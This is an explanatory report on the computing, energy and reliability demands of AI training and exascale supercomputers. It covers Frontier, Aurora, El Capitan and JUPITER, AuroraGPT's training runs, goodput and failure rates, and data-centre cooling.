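# Exascale and high-end computing for AI: energy, reliability and the limits of national supercomputing programmes

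## What a supercomputer must do for AI, and how its power and reliability are measured

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers that share a fast network and work together on one problem. Governments own the best-known ones and use them mainly for scientific simulations of the climate, new materials and the ageing of nuclear weapons. Companies own the largest AI machines, which they use to train AI models and then run them for users. Both must supply their machines with tens or hundreds of megawatts of electricity, remove the heat this produces, and keep tens of thousands of chips working together even though, with so many, some fail every day.

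The word "exascale" comes from scientific computing. Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An exascale machine performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s (one exaflop/s, or a billion billion operations a second) in double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, on the standard High Performance Linpack (HPL) test. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by HPL twice a year, counted five such machines in June 2026. LineShine in Shenzhen leads with 2.198 exaflop/s, ahead of El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California with 1.809. TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten in November.

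### From chip to machine

El Capitan's basic chip is AMD's MI300A, which combines an ordinary processor (CPU) with a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU does thousands of similar calculations in parallel, and chips that do this are called accelerators. Each MI300A has 128 gigabytes of fast memory. Four of them make a node, the smallest unit that runs as a separate computer. LLNL's system page, *El Capitan*, lists 11,520 nodes, and so 46,080 GPUs. The nodes fill 90 cabinets. The Slingshot network links them in a "dragonfly" layout, in which switches form groups and the groups link directly to one another, so a message between any two nodes crosses only a few switches.

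A supercomputer also needs fast storage, because long jobs save their state at intervals, in what engineers call a checkpoint, and restart from it after a failure. LLNL (2026) lists El Capitan's shared file system at 401 petabytes and about 2.6 terabytes a second, and the machine's memory at 5,760 tebibytes, or 6.3 petabytes. Copying all of that memory to the file system would take about 40 minutes. El Capitan therefore has a second layer of storage close to the nodes, roughly nine times as fast, which cuts the copy to under five minutes.

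An AI cluster has the same layers, but their relative importance differs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, a US developer of open models, trained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, and each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack, counting both directions. Between racks, each GPU has 400 gigabits a second in each direction, about an eighteenth of the speed. So the parts of the job that exchange the most data have to stay within one rack. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job and kept the other eight as warm spares, running low-priority work on them.

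### Simulation in 64 bits, training in 16 or 8

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare it to writing the same sum as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The longer form carries more information but requires more memory and computation.

A simulation of the atmosphere computes each moment from the one before, over many thousands of steps, so a small rounding error can grow. Most such codes therefore use FP64, which takes eight bytes per number. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the model, in directions estimated from samples of text. Those estimates are already noisy, so coarse rounding does little harm, and developers can use BF16 (two bytes) or FP8 (one byte). In practice they mix formats. For example, Reflection kept Beam's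 weights mostly in BF16 but used 32 bits for master copies and several sensitive operations.

Chip makers have shifted their designs towards AI, where the money is. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's B200 chip delivers about 40 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP/s) in FP64, while the later B300 delivers only 1.2 in FP64 but 5,000 in FP8. Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, home of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, argues that software can split FP64 matrix work into many FP8 operations and reassemble an answer of double-precision quality, so that much of simulation could run on AI chips. The argument is conditional and relies heavily on a performance model. Matsuoka also concedes exceptions. The three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common building block of simulations, would take five to seven times as long in software as the chip's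 memory speed allows. AMD seems less convinced by emulation, but NVIDIA has committed to it and advertises about 200 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 for its Rubin chip, against 33 in native hardware.

Because the two kinds of arithmetic differ so much, an HPL rank is a poor guide to performance on AI work. HPL solves one large system of N linear equations in FP64, which takes about (2/3)N³ operations, and divides that count by the running time. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes solving a system with N of 28.8 million on Aurora, the exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That requires 1.6×10^22 operations, which take a little over four hours at 1.012 exaflop/s.

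A related test, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do most of a similar job in lower precision and then refine the answer to FP64 accuracy. Aurora reached 11.64 exaflop/s on this test. LineShine reached 7.92, although its HPL score is more than twice Aurora's. TOP500 links this result to LineShine's CPU-only design, which has no low-precision accelerators. Pilz and colleagues also compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two are close on HPL, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaflop/s, but Eagle's GPUs give it nearly seven times Fugaku's peak in FP8.

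HPL-MxP is also an imperfect measure of AI speed. In *HPL MxP*, the supercomputing engineer Lockwood points out that large runs spend almost all their time on low-precision matrix arithmetic, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the score for the same problem. After FP8 entries appeared in late 2025, the organisers set 16 bits as the minimum. Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, so some company machines are missing from the list.

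HPL also overstates how fast machines run simulations, because real codes often spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory. HPCG tests this kind of work. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks LineShine first with 22.00 petaflop/s, one percent of its HPL score. Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but nearly matches it on HPCG (16.00 against 17.41 petaflop/s).

### One step of synchronous training

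Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the simplest version of this step, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and receives its own share of a batch of text.

1. In the forward pass, each chip runs its text through the model and measures how far the predictions are from the actual next words.
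2. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes, for every parameter, how a small change would alter the error. These numbers are the gradients.
3. All chips combine their gradients over the network, an operation called all-reduce, and each ends up with the same total. Much of this can overlap with the backward pass.
4. Each chip applies the same update to its copy of the parameters.

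The next step has to start from identical parameters, so no chip can begin it until the slowest has delivered its gradients.

Large models do not fit on one chip. With the usual training method, each parameter needs about 10 bytes, so a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory holds at most about 9 billion parameters, and Beam has 501 billion. Engineers therefore split the model as well as the text. They divide the matrices inside each layer among several chips (tensor parallelism), or give successive layers to successive chips (pipeline parallelism). *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains how one slow chip can then delay the whole job. It slows the chips that share its layers, which leaves the next stage of the pipeline without work, and the late pipeline holds up the all-reduce that every other copy of the model needs.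 If one of 6,144 GPUs runs 10% slower than the rest and nothing hides the delay, the job loses as much throughput as if about 600 GPUs had been removed.

A dead chip is worse, because its gradients are missing and often part of the model is too. In a plain synchronous run, the whole job stops, the scheduler finds a replacement node, every chip reloads the last checkpoint, and the machine repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint.

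Chips or nodes that still work but run slowly are called stragglers, and they are common. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each would have taken with evenly matched workers. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Uneven division of the layers, uneven text lengths and pauses for garbage collection (the programming language's clearing of unused memory) mattered more than faulty hardware, which was seldom the cause. A simple remedy for the pauses is to switch off automatic collection and make all processes collect together every 50 steps, as Reflection did.

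Simulations and HPL also synchronise, but El Capitan's HPL run of November 2024 took 1.75 hours, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, while Beam's main training run took 21.9 days. A machine can complete a record HPL run between two failures, but it cannot train a large model in that time.

### Failures, goodput and utilisation

The mean time between failures is the average running time between two failures that interrupt the job. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, gives the basic relation for a machine whose chips all fail at the same average rate:

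mean time between failures of the machine = mean time between interruptions of one chip ÷ number of chips

The same division works for other parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software, repeats an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. (Five years is 43,800 hours, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 26 minutes.) Beam's run used a sixteenth as many GPUs and had 103 recoveries, about one every five hours.

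What those interruptions cost shows up in goodput:

goodput = time spent on steps that count towards the final model ÷ total time

The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts goodput at 77.0% for the whole run. That includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work; without them the figure would be about 83%. For the last fifth of the steps, the team relaunched the job with better hardware detection, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose to 92.3%, so a good part of the earlier loss was fixable.

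Goodput figures from different firms do not compare well. *LayerCheck* (2026) uses a close relative, the effective training time ratio, which explicitly counts time spent on checkpoints as loss. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) splits goodput into scheduling, runtime and program goodput, and the last of these overlaps with what most others treat as a separate quantity, utilisation:

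utilisation = operations per second that the model's arithmetic requires ÷ peak operations per second of the chips

The numerator is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Beam activates only 23.4 billion of its parameters per token, so only those count. Its utilisation was 21% in steady running. This is low, but a chip's rated speed is always hard to reach. *How to Scale Your Model*, the introduction to the Google DeepMind textbook, warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily end up doing only a tenth of that if it spends its time moving parameters in memory.

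Beam's utilisation averaged 18% over the run because it recovered slowly after each restart. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but returning to 95% of full speed took 50 minutes, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before reaching that speed. The goodput figure does not reflect this slow running. Multiplying 18% utilisation by 77% goodput shows that roughly 14% of the chips' theoretical capacity went into training the model.

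### Two measures of power

The Green500 list ranks the TOP500 machines by efficiency:

gigaflops per watt = HPL speed in billions of FLOP/s ÷ watts drawn

By LLNL's figures, El Capitan draws 29.6 megawatts during HPL, which works out to about 61 gigaflop/s per watt. LineShine reaches 52. KAIROS in Toulouse was the most efficient system in June 2026 at 73.28, but it delivers only 3 petaflop/s, and TOP500 (2026) notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems of the same technology get larger. This measure is based on HPL performance, so it shares the ranking's weakness and does not measure operations per watt in BF16 or FP8.

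Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, concerns the building:

PUE = total power of the site ÷ power that reaches the computing equipment

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a site uses divided by the power that goes to its computing equipment. The rest goes mostly to cooling and losses in power conversion, and a perfect site would score 1. Pilz and colleagues use 1.14 as the average for specialised AI data centres in 2023, against 1.43 for US data centres as a whole. A low PUE does not mean the electricity did useful work, because power drawn by a GPU waiting for a straggler still counts in full as power for computing.

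### From operations to days and gigawatt-hours

With these quantities, one can convert the size of a training run into time and electricity. Consider a hypothetical run of 10^26 operations, about 6,000 times as many as Aurora's HPL run, though in lower-precision arithmetic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the US AI Diffusion Framework, since dropped, used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models", while the EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. The hypothetical run uses 100,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and a power draw of 1.5 kilowatts.

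- Useful speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP/s
- Time: 10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- Power: 100,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = 150 megawatts
- Energy: 150 megawatts × 694 hours = about 104 gigawatt-hours

The example above takes its chip figures from Colossus, a machine built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and is half its size. Colossus was the leading system in the data of Pilz and colleagues in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, a 16-bit peak of 2×10^20 FLOP/s and a need for about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. NVIDIA rates the H100, the main chip in Colossus, at 700 watts, and the rest is overhead. Pilz and colleagues multiply a chip's rating by 2.03 to cover processors, switches and storage, then by the PUE, which they estimate at 1.10 for 2025. For the H100, this gives 1.56 kilowatts. Lockwood puts one building of a large AI campus at 30 to 50 megawatts,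 so the example fills three to five buildings. It draws about five times as much power as El Capitan does during HPL.

The 40% is the least certain figure here. At Beam's steady 21%, the same run would take 55 days. The 29-day estimate also excludes time lost to failures, and a goodput of 77% would lengthen it to 38 days. For any given running time, the energy figure is probably too high, since 1.5 kilowatts is peak demand and average consumption is lower.

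### Inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It needs only the forward pass and does not need the whole machine at once. Operators load many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips and serving its own requests. If a chip fails, only the copy using it stops.

Beam's later training used reinforcement learning, which needs both inference and training. The model attempts tasks through inference, and the training software then adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage, with four to five on inference for every one on training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the team could repair a failed inference server locally by moving its work to a healthy node, but a failure in the trainer meant restarting from a checkpoint. During one reinforcement learning run, a large fault took down several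 whole racks, and about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch were lost.

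## The United States exascale machines: Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

The first three exascale machines on the TOP500 list all belong to the US Department of Energy (DOE). Frontier is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore. Outside researchers can apply for time on Frontier and Aurora, while the branch of the department that maintains nuclear weapons pays for El Capitan. The speeds and power figures below come from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and the ratios are calculated from them.

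| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | AMD MI250X | Intel Max 1550 | AMD MI300A |
| HPL speed (exaflop/s) | 1.353 | 1.012 | 1.809 |
| HPL speed as share of theoretical peak | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Power during HPL (megawatts) | 24.6 | 38.7 | 29.7 |
| Gigaflops per watt | 55.0 | 26.2 | 60.9 |
| Megawatts per exaflop/s | 18.2 | 38.2 | 16.4 |

### Twenty megawatts for an exaflop

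In 2008, when the fastest computers had just reached a thousandth of an exaflop/s, the computer architect Peter Kogge led a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on how to build a machine a thousand times faster. Even the group's most aggressive design, based on technology it expected by 2015, would have drawn about 67 megawatts, while DOE's goal was about 20. DOE set that goal largely because of the cost of electricity. By a common rule of thumb, a megawatt drawn all year costs about a million dollars, so the 67-megawatt design would have cost some $47 million a year more to run than a 20-megawatt machine.

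The goal is easier to grasp per operation. A watt is one joule per second, so 20 megawatts spread over 10^18 operations a second leaves 20×10^-12 joules, or 20 picojoules, for each operation. Megawatts per exaflop/s and picojoules per operation are therefore always the same number. For El Capitan, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives an efficiency of 60.94 gigaflops per watt, which works out as follows:

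- Power: 1.809×10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 60.94×10^9 FLOP/s per watt = 29.7 megawatts
- Energy per operation: 1 ÷ (60.94×10^9) = 16.4 picojoules
- Power per exaflop/s: 29.7 ÷ 1.809 = 16.4 megawatts

El Capitan and Frontier both meet the goal of 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, although each draws more than 20 megawatts in total because it is faster than one exaflop/s. Aurora misses the goal by nearly a factor of two. These results apply only to HPL. On HPCG, a test dominated by memory access, El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflop/s. If it drew the same power there, each useful operation would take about 1,700 picojoules, a hundred times as much as on HPL.

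### How the designers saved energy

The largest energy saving came from accelerators. An ordinary processor core spends much of its energy fetching, decoding and predicting instructions. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once, so it uses less of this energy per calculation. Each of Frontier's GPUs draws up to 560 watts, twice as much as those in Summit, its predecessor at Oak Ridge, but Frontier has ten times Summit's peak speed with only about a third more GPUs.

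Moving a number also takes energy, often far more than the arithmetic, and the amount rises with distance. The designers therefore put stacks of fast memory in the same package as the processor. Aurora's in-package memory supplies 28 times the bandwidth of its ordinary memory (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, *Aurora*, 2025). Intel also enlarged the small caches inside each GPU. To multiply two large n×n matrices with a cache that holds M numbers, a chip has to fetch an amount of data proportional to n³/√M from slower memory, so doubling the cache cuts this traffic by about 29%. The cores in Aurora's GPUs are roughly twice as large as those in comparable chips.

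El Capitan's CPU and GPU parts share one memory, so they don't need to copy data to each other. On Aurora, data copied between the CPU and GPU crosses a link designed for 64 gigabytes a second, while the GPU reads its own memory at about 2,100 gigabytes a second. All three machines cool their chips with liquid piped directly to them, which removes the need for most fans.

Kogge's group was not exactly wrong, though. Its projection assumed 2015 chips, and Frontier arrived in 2022, so seven more years of shrinking transistors explain part of the difference.

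On Aurora, the energy used per operation more than doubles between a single GPU and the full machine. Allen and colleagues measured 29.2 teraflop/s in FP64 matrix multiplication on one GPU rated at a sustained 500 watts. That is about 17 picojoules per operation, which is within the goal. A whole node, with six GPUs and two CPUs, reaches 145 teraflop/s on HPL within 4 kilowatts, or about 28 picojoules per operation. In the full HPL run, the average node reached only about 110 teraflop/s because it spent time waiting for other nodes, which alone raises the energy per operation to about 36 picojoules. The network and other equipment account for most of the remaining increase to 38.

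A design choice probably explains part of why Aurora trails the AMD machines on HPL. AMD gave its matrix units extra FP64 speed, which suits HPL very well. Intel kept fast FP64 in the more general vector units, which Allen and colleagues argue benefits a wider range of scientific codes. If so, HPL understates Aurora's usefulness to its actual users.

### Frontier's first year and Aurora's ten

Frontier took first place on the TOP500 in May 2022, according to *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, a record from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the machine. Ordinary users did not get access until April 2023, according to OLCF's 2024 user survey. Scott Atchley, the facility's technology chief, told ITPro that he had regretted taking the job for only two weeks, during Frontier's deployment. ITPro's article, *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, presents the episode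 as an example of how much chaos a fairly small fault can cause.

Justin Whitt, Frontier's programme director, said in 2022 that the mean time between failures on a machine of this size is hours rather than days. Even reliable parts can produce this failure rate. Frontier has about 37,600 GPUs, so if GPUs were the only cause and one failed every four hours, each would still run for an average of 17 years between failures. Not every failure affects every job, and a job on a fifth of the machine, roughly the size Frontier was built to run, would encounter one of those failures about every 20 hours.

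Frontier was in routine use by 2024, but some problems remained. OLCF's operational assessment for that year quotes a project team thanking a staff member for helping to resolve "some hanging and node crash issues", though a single comment cannot establish how often such failures occurred.

Aurora had a much harder start. WikiChip records that DOE announced it in April 2015 as a 180-petaflop/s machine for delivery in 2018. Intel then cancelled its planned processor, and Argonne and Intel replaced the plan with an exascale machine for 2021. In March 2019 The Next Platform reported that Argonne expected a sustained exaflop/s by the end of 2021. Aurora missed that date too. Its first HPL result, in November 2023, was 585 petaflop/s, and Lockwood dates the exascale result to six months later. General users got access on 27 January 2025, about seven years after the original delivery date and three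 after the second.

Aurora, as delivered, has eleven times the peak speed of the machine DOE first announced. WikiChip puts the price of the system at around $600 million, which does not include the disruption the delay caused for scientists who had planned their work around the machine.

The two HPL results also provide evidence about reliability. Goto and colleagues used 5,439 nodes for the first and 9,234 for the second. Speed per node rose only slightly, from about 108 to 110 teraflop/s, so almost all of the gain came from running more nodes together for several hours. At that scale the team ran into stalls. In a collective operation, where many processes exchange data together, one slow network link makes all of them wait. The team replaced part of this traffic with direct messages between pairs of processes to keep local delays from spreading. It had too little time on the full machine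 to test each change separately, so it is unclear how much this one helped.

### Automated repair on Aurora

Aurora's network has nearly 85,000 interface cards and 5,600 switches, according to *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025). Allen and colleagues report that Aurora's failure rates match those of recent large AI training clusters, which suggests that a machine's size affects its failure rate more than who owns it does.

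During acceptance testing, faults came in bursts and often overwhelmed the maintenance teams. The operators therefore built software that handles most of the routine:

1. When a node reports an error, the software takes it out of service and collects its logs.
2. It looks up the node's history in a central database, which also holds firmware versions, past repairs and the jobs that ran there.
3. A "multi-strike" policy then prescribes a response according to the type of error and how often it has occurred before.
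4. The software runs the prescribed diagnostics and any repairs that need no new parts.
5. The node either returns to service or gets a ticket for replacement.

Counting strikes matters because a single error is weak evidence that a node is faulty. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip, and replacing the chip would waste money. But a node that keeps failing will crash one job after another if it goes back into service each time. The thresholds come from statistics on past failures, so they can differ by type of failure, such as a memory error or a lost network link.

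*Fine-grained Automated Failure Management for Extreme-Scale GPU Accelerated Systems* is a paper from SC25, the 2025 supercomputing conference. A summary of the same name by the consultancy OwnYourAI gives second-hand figures for automated failure management: more than 100 policy entries, average availability of 98.42%, over 30 person-years of effort saved and an 84-fold cut in the mean time to repair a compute blade, compared with manual work.

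The 84-fold figure needs some care in any case. Availability is the share of time a part is in working order:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

At 98.42% availability, repair takes about 1.6% as long as the running time between failures. If every repair had taken 84 times as long, Aurora's availability would have been about 43%. The comparison is therefore probably with slow manual cases, in which a broken blade waited days or weeks for an expert, rather than with a well-staffed manual operation. The availability figure is more useful. If it refers to nodes, about 170 of Aurora's 10,624 are down on average.

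Quick repair also helps a long training run less than one might expect from the numbers. It returns nodes to the pool sooner, so the next job can start or find a spare. But nodes fail just as often, except where repair catches those that fail repeatedly, and a synchronous job still stops when one of its nodes fails.

Some faults raise no error, and the hardware returns a wrong number. To find them, the operators run tests during idle time and maintenance, using programs whose output should be identical down to the last bit. A random selection of these tests also runs before every job. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Early User Notes and Known Issues* still tells users to expect weekly maintenance, verify their results and watch for hangs.

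### Training language models on the three machines

Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested how well Frontier could train very large models. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 38% utilisation for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36% for 175 billion and 32% for one trillion. The 175-billion test scaled to 1,024 GPUs and the trillion-parameter test to 3,072. The utilisation figures are well above Beam's 21% on newer chips, although Beam activates only some of its parameters per token, which makes high utilisation harder. The Frontier runs were performance tests that measured the speed of a training step, so nobody had to keep a job running until a model was finished.

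Argonne's AuroraGPT project has tried to do that. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, lists its main runs as of August 2026:

| Parameters | Nodes | GPUs | Tokens processed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 256 | 1,536 | 4.67 trillion | complete |
| 2 billion (reference run) | 256 | 1,536 | 7.77 trillion | complete |
| 20 billion | 512 | 3,072 | 605 billion | 13% done |
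| 20 billion | 256 | 1,536 | 159 billion | 3% done |
| 80 billion | 512 | 3,072 | almost none | failed by step 14 |

Utilisation was 9–12% for the small models and 17–22% for the 20-billion-parameter models, whose larger matrices keep the GPUs busier in each step. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the longest finished run took about 9×10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the old US threshold of 10^26. Each of these runs used less than 5% of Aurora.

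If all 63,744 of Aurora's GPUs ran at a fifth of the 420 teraflop/s that Allen and colleagues measured on one of them in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations would take about seven months. Foreman's slides do not state the rated peak used to calculate the utilisation percentages. If it is higher than 420 teraflop/s, the run would be shorter, perhaps four or five months. Either way, dozens of science projects would have to give up their time on the machine, and the job would have to keep running on twenty times as many nodes as any AuroraGPT run has used.

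Several things held the project back, and only some of them were hardware faults.

Python, the language of most AI software, opens thousands of small files when it loads. When 50,000 processes do this at once, they overload the server that keeps track of where files are. On more than 256 nodes, copying the software to each node by ordinary means takes one to two hours. Foreman's team wrote a tool that copies it to a few nodes, which then pass it on to others in turn. This takes 70 seconds for 8 nodes and about 12.5 minutes for 4,096.

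Sometimes a job hangs because the network stops in the middle of a collective operation. No process crashes, so each one still appears to be running while it waits for the others, and the job can stay stuck until its allotted time runs out. The team's crude but sensible remedy is a watchdog program that kills any job that prints nothing for 30 minutes. One night in May 2026, a run stopped printing after step 37. The watchdog killed it half an hour later, other software swapped out a node, and the job restarted within seconds without human intervention. There was no error message to show which node to replace, so the choice was a guess, and the successful restart does not prove it was right.

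For planning, Foreman assumes that each node fails about once a year, so a 512-node job would lose one about every 17 hours. The team now requests 522 nodes and keeps ten as spares, enough for about a week at that rate. The larger 20-billion run had been stuck for weeks before the team relaunched it with spares, after which it advanced from step 4,400 to step 5,400.

Saving a 232-gigabyte checkpoint of the 20-billion-parameter model stops training for 23.6 seconds. Writing the checkpoint in the background cuts the pause to 5.4 seconds. On 512 or more nodes, the first version of this method crashed the job because the writes competed with training traffic on the same network.

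The 80-billion-parameter run failed for a different reason. Its gradients overflowed to NaN ("not a number") within 14 steps with each of three optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. Foreman blames BF16 arithmetic at that model's width rather than poor tuning. The remedy was starting training more slowly, capping gradient size and splitting the model differently across GPUs. One of the three failed attempts used about 6,100 node-hours.

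DOE allocates much of the time on Frontier and Aurora through a competition called INCITE, which favours jobs that need a large part of the machine. Allen and colleagues give Aurora's 2025 threshold as 20% of the machine, or about 2,000 nodes. This suits a large simulation but can be too many nodes for training a mid-sized language model. The simplest way to use more nodes is to give each its own share of the text, which enlarges the batch. Up to a point, doubling the batch halves the number of training steps. Beyond that point, the extra text in each batch adds little, and training may become unstable. Foreman says that 2,000-node jobs are past it. The team can instead split the model across more nodes, but this increases network traffic.

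Most AI software appears first for NVIDIA chips. Argonne maintains its own version of the training program torchtitan for Intel GPUs, and merged changes from the original into it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team runs 50 training steps and checks that the results match those of the earlier version bit for bit. A company with NVIDIA hardware avoids most of this work.

Aurora's official AI benchmark results look much better than these runs, but the benchmarks were easier because they didn't require thousands of nodes to finish a step together. Allen and colleagues report that Aurora ran the cancer-research program CANDLE Uno 130 times as fast as a 20-petaflop/s reference machine. Each node ran 48 separate copies, each training its own small model. The image model ResNet-50 used 9,918 nodes in total, but in groups of 171.

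El Capitan's best-known AI result is also of this easier kind, because most of the work was inference, which spreads well over independent nodes. LLNL (2025) describes a workflow that predicted more than 2,400 protein structures a second and cut an eight-day computation to about 11 hours. The output helped train OpenFold3, an open model of molecular structure.

### Did the government take the risk for industry?

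DOE often justifies these machines partly by how they help companies. *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)* (Finkel, 2026), a slide deck from the office that funds Frontier and Aurora, lists "derisking for industry" among the benefits. It credits Titan, a 2012 Oak Ridge machine, with making GPUs viable for scientific computing, and Summit with making them viable for AI, since NVIDIA added Tensor Cores (units for low-precision matrix arithmetic) to the chip Summit used. In this account, Frontier and Aurora similarly helped AMD and Intel.

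The claim is strongest for AMD. Frontier was a very large order for a GPU maker with little presence in the field. The Italian oil and gas company Eni later bought HPC6, which TOP500 lists with the same processors, accelerators and network as Frontier. Eni's newer HPC7 uses El Capitan's design. In both cases the government paid for the first large machine and found the early faults. However, Eni runs simulations, so its purchases are better evidence about scientific computing than about AI.

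The argument is less convincing for Summit. NVIDIA announced the chip with Tensor Cores in 2017, a year before Summit opened, and internet companies were already buying GPUs for AI by then. Google had put matrix units into its own TPU chips by 2015 without any public supercomputer. The 2012 image-recognition model that started the rush to GPUs was trained on two gaming cards. A large government order surely helped NVIDIA, but it is very unlikely that Tensor Cores depended on it.

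Aurora was a gamble that mostly failed. Early science teams had six years of access to test hardware and unfinished Intel software, which they helped to debug, and this work was a public investment in a supplier's product. Yet Aurora is the only machine in TOP500's November 2025 top ten with Intel GPUs. The Slingshot network, which all three DOE machines use, has not become the standard in AI either. Microsoft's Eagle, the largest cloud machine on that list, uses NVIDIA's InfiniBand.

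In DOE's defence, a programme that takes risks will back some losers, and supporting three chip makers gave DOE, and perhaps others, an alternative to NVIDIA. This seems right to me as far as AMD goes, but it is a case for competition among suppliers, which is narrower than Finkel's claim to have "shaped the AI landscape".

 

Much of the technology now moves from industry to the national laboratories. AuroraGPT runs on PyTorch and torchtitan, which developed around Meta's AI work, and Foreman's main reference for failures at scale is Meta's Llama 3 training run.

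## JUPITER: cooling and data-centre design in Germany's exascale machine

Public supercomputer centres were ahead of the AI companies in cooling. JUPITER is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre west of Cologne. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, pays half of JUPITER's cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia share the rest. German operators have a strong reason to save power because electricity costs at least 2.5 times as much in Germany as in the United States, according to The Next Platform's *Thinking Outside Of The Box With The Jupiter Supercomputer Datacenter*.

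The machine has 5,884 nodes, each with four NVIDIA GH200 superchips, which pair a CPU with a GPU. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists it at 1.000 exaflop/s and 15.8 megawatts, or 63.3 gigaflops per watt, and ranks it fifth in November 2026. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* calls it the most energy-efficient machine in the exascale class. It is also the only one of the five fastest to meet DOE's old goal literally, delivering an exaflop/s on less than 20 megawatts in total.

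### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat. Each superchip can draw 680 watts and a rack holds 192 of them, so by TOP500's power figure a full rack gives off about 129 kilowatts during HPL. Suarez, Bockelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany*, describe the usual route out of the building at eight German centres, Jülich among them:

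1. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits on the chip and takes up its heat.
2. Coolant carries the heat to a heat exchanger, where it warms the building's water without mixing with it.
3. The building's water carries the heat to a second heat exchanger. At Jülich this water reaches the racks at 36 °C and leaves them at just over 40 °C.
4. A third loop, filled with water and antifreeze, takes the heat outdoors.
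5. Fans blow outside air over the pipes of a cooler, and the liquid returns.

Water is well suited to cooling because it carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. Even so, removing 15.8 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 380 litres a second. Fanless systems designed for liquid cooling pass more than 95% of their heat to the water. Air-cooled servers with cold plates added later typically pass about 70%, and the room's air conditioning removes the rest.

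The inlet temperature matters because heat flows only from warmer to colder things. An outdoor cooler can cool water only to a few degrees above the air temperature. If the gap is 5 degrees, a machine that needs water at 18 °C can use outside air only when the air is below 13 °C. For the rest of the year it needs a chiller, a large refrigerator whose compressor pumps heat from cold water to warmer air. A chiller that moves four units of heat per unit of electricity would need about 4 megawatts to cool a machine like JUPITER. A machine that can use water at 36 °C needs air below 31 °C, which Germany has for nearly all of the year. On the hottest days, operators can spray the coolers with water to cool them by evaporation, but this increases water consumption. Suarez and colleagues conclude that inlet temperatures of 30 to 40 °C make chillers unnecessary in Germany all year round.

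Bacteria and algae grow well in warm water, and Jülich is one of three centres in the survey that report problems with water quality. Biocides help, but some additives feed other organisms, so most of the centres keep the water extremely clean instead and test it regularly.

### Fifty containers instead of a building

According to Schöne's *Exascale computer Jupiter*, Jülich first planned a multi-storey building for JUPITER but dropped it when construction costs rose after the pandemic. The machine was instead installed in about 50 containers on a concrete slab of 85 by 42 metres. Data Center Dynamics' *Eviden to build modular pre-fab data center in Germany to host* lists 20 for computing equipment, 15 for power and 10 for entrance, workshop and storage. The French manufacturer Eviden fits racks, cooling and cabling into the containers at its factory in Angers. On site, workers join containers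 in pairs and remove the wall between them to make a room wide enough for two rows of racks.

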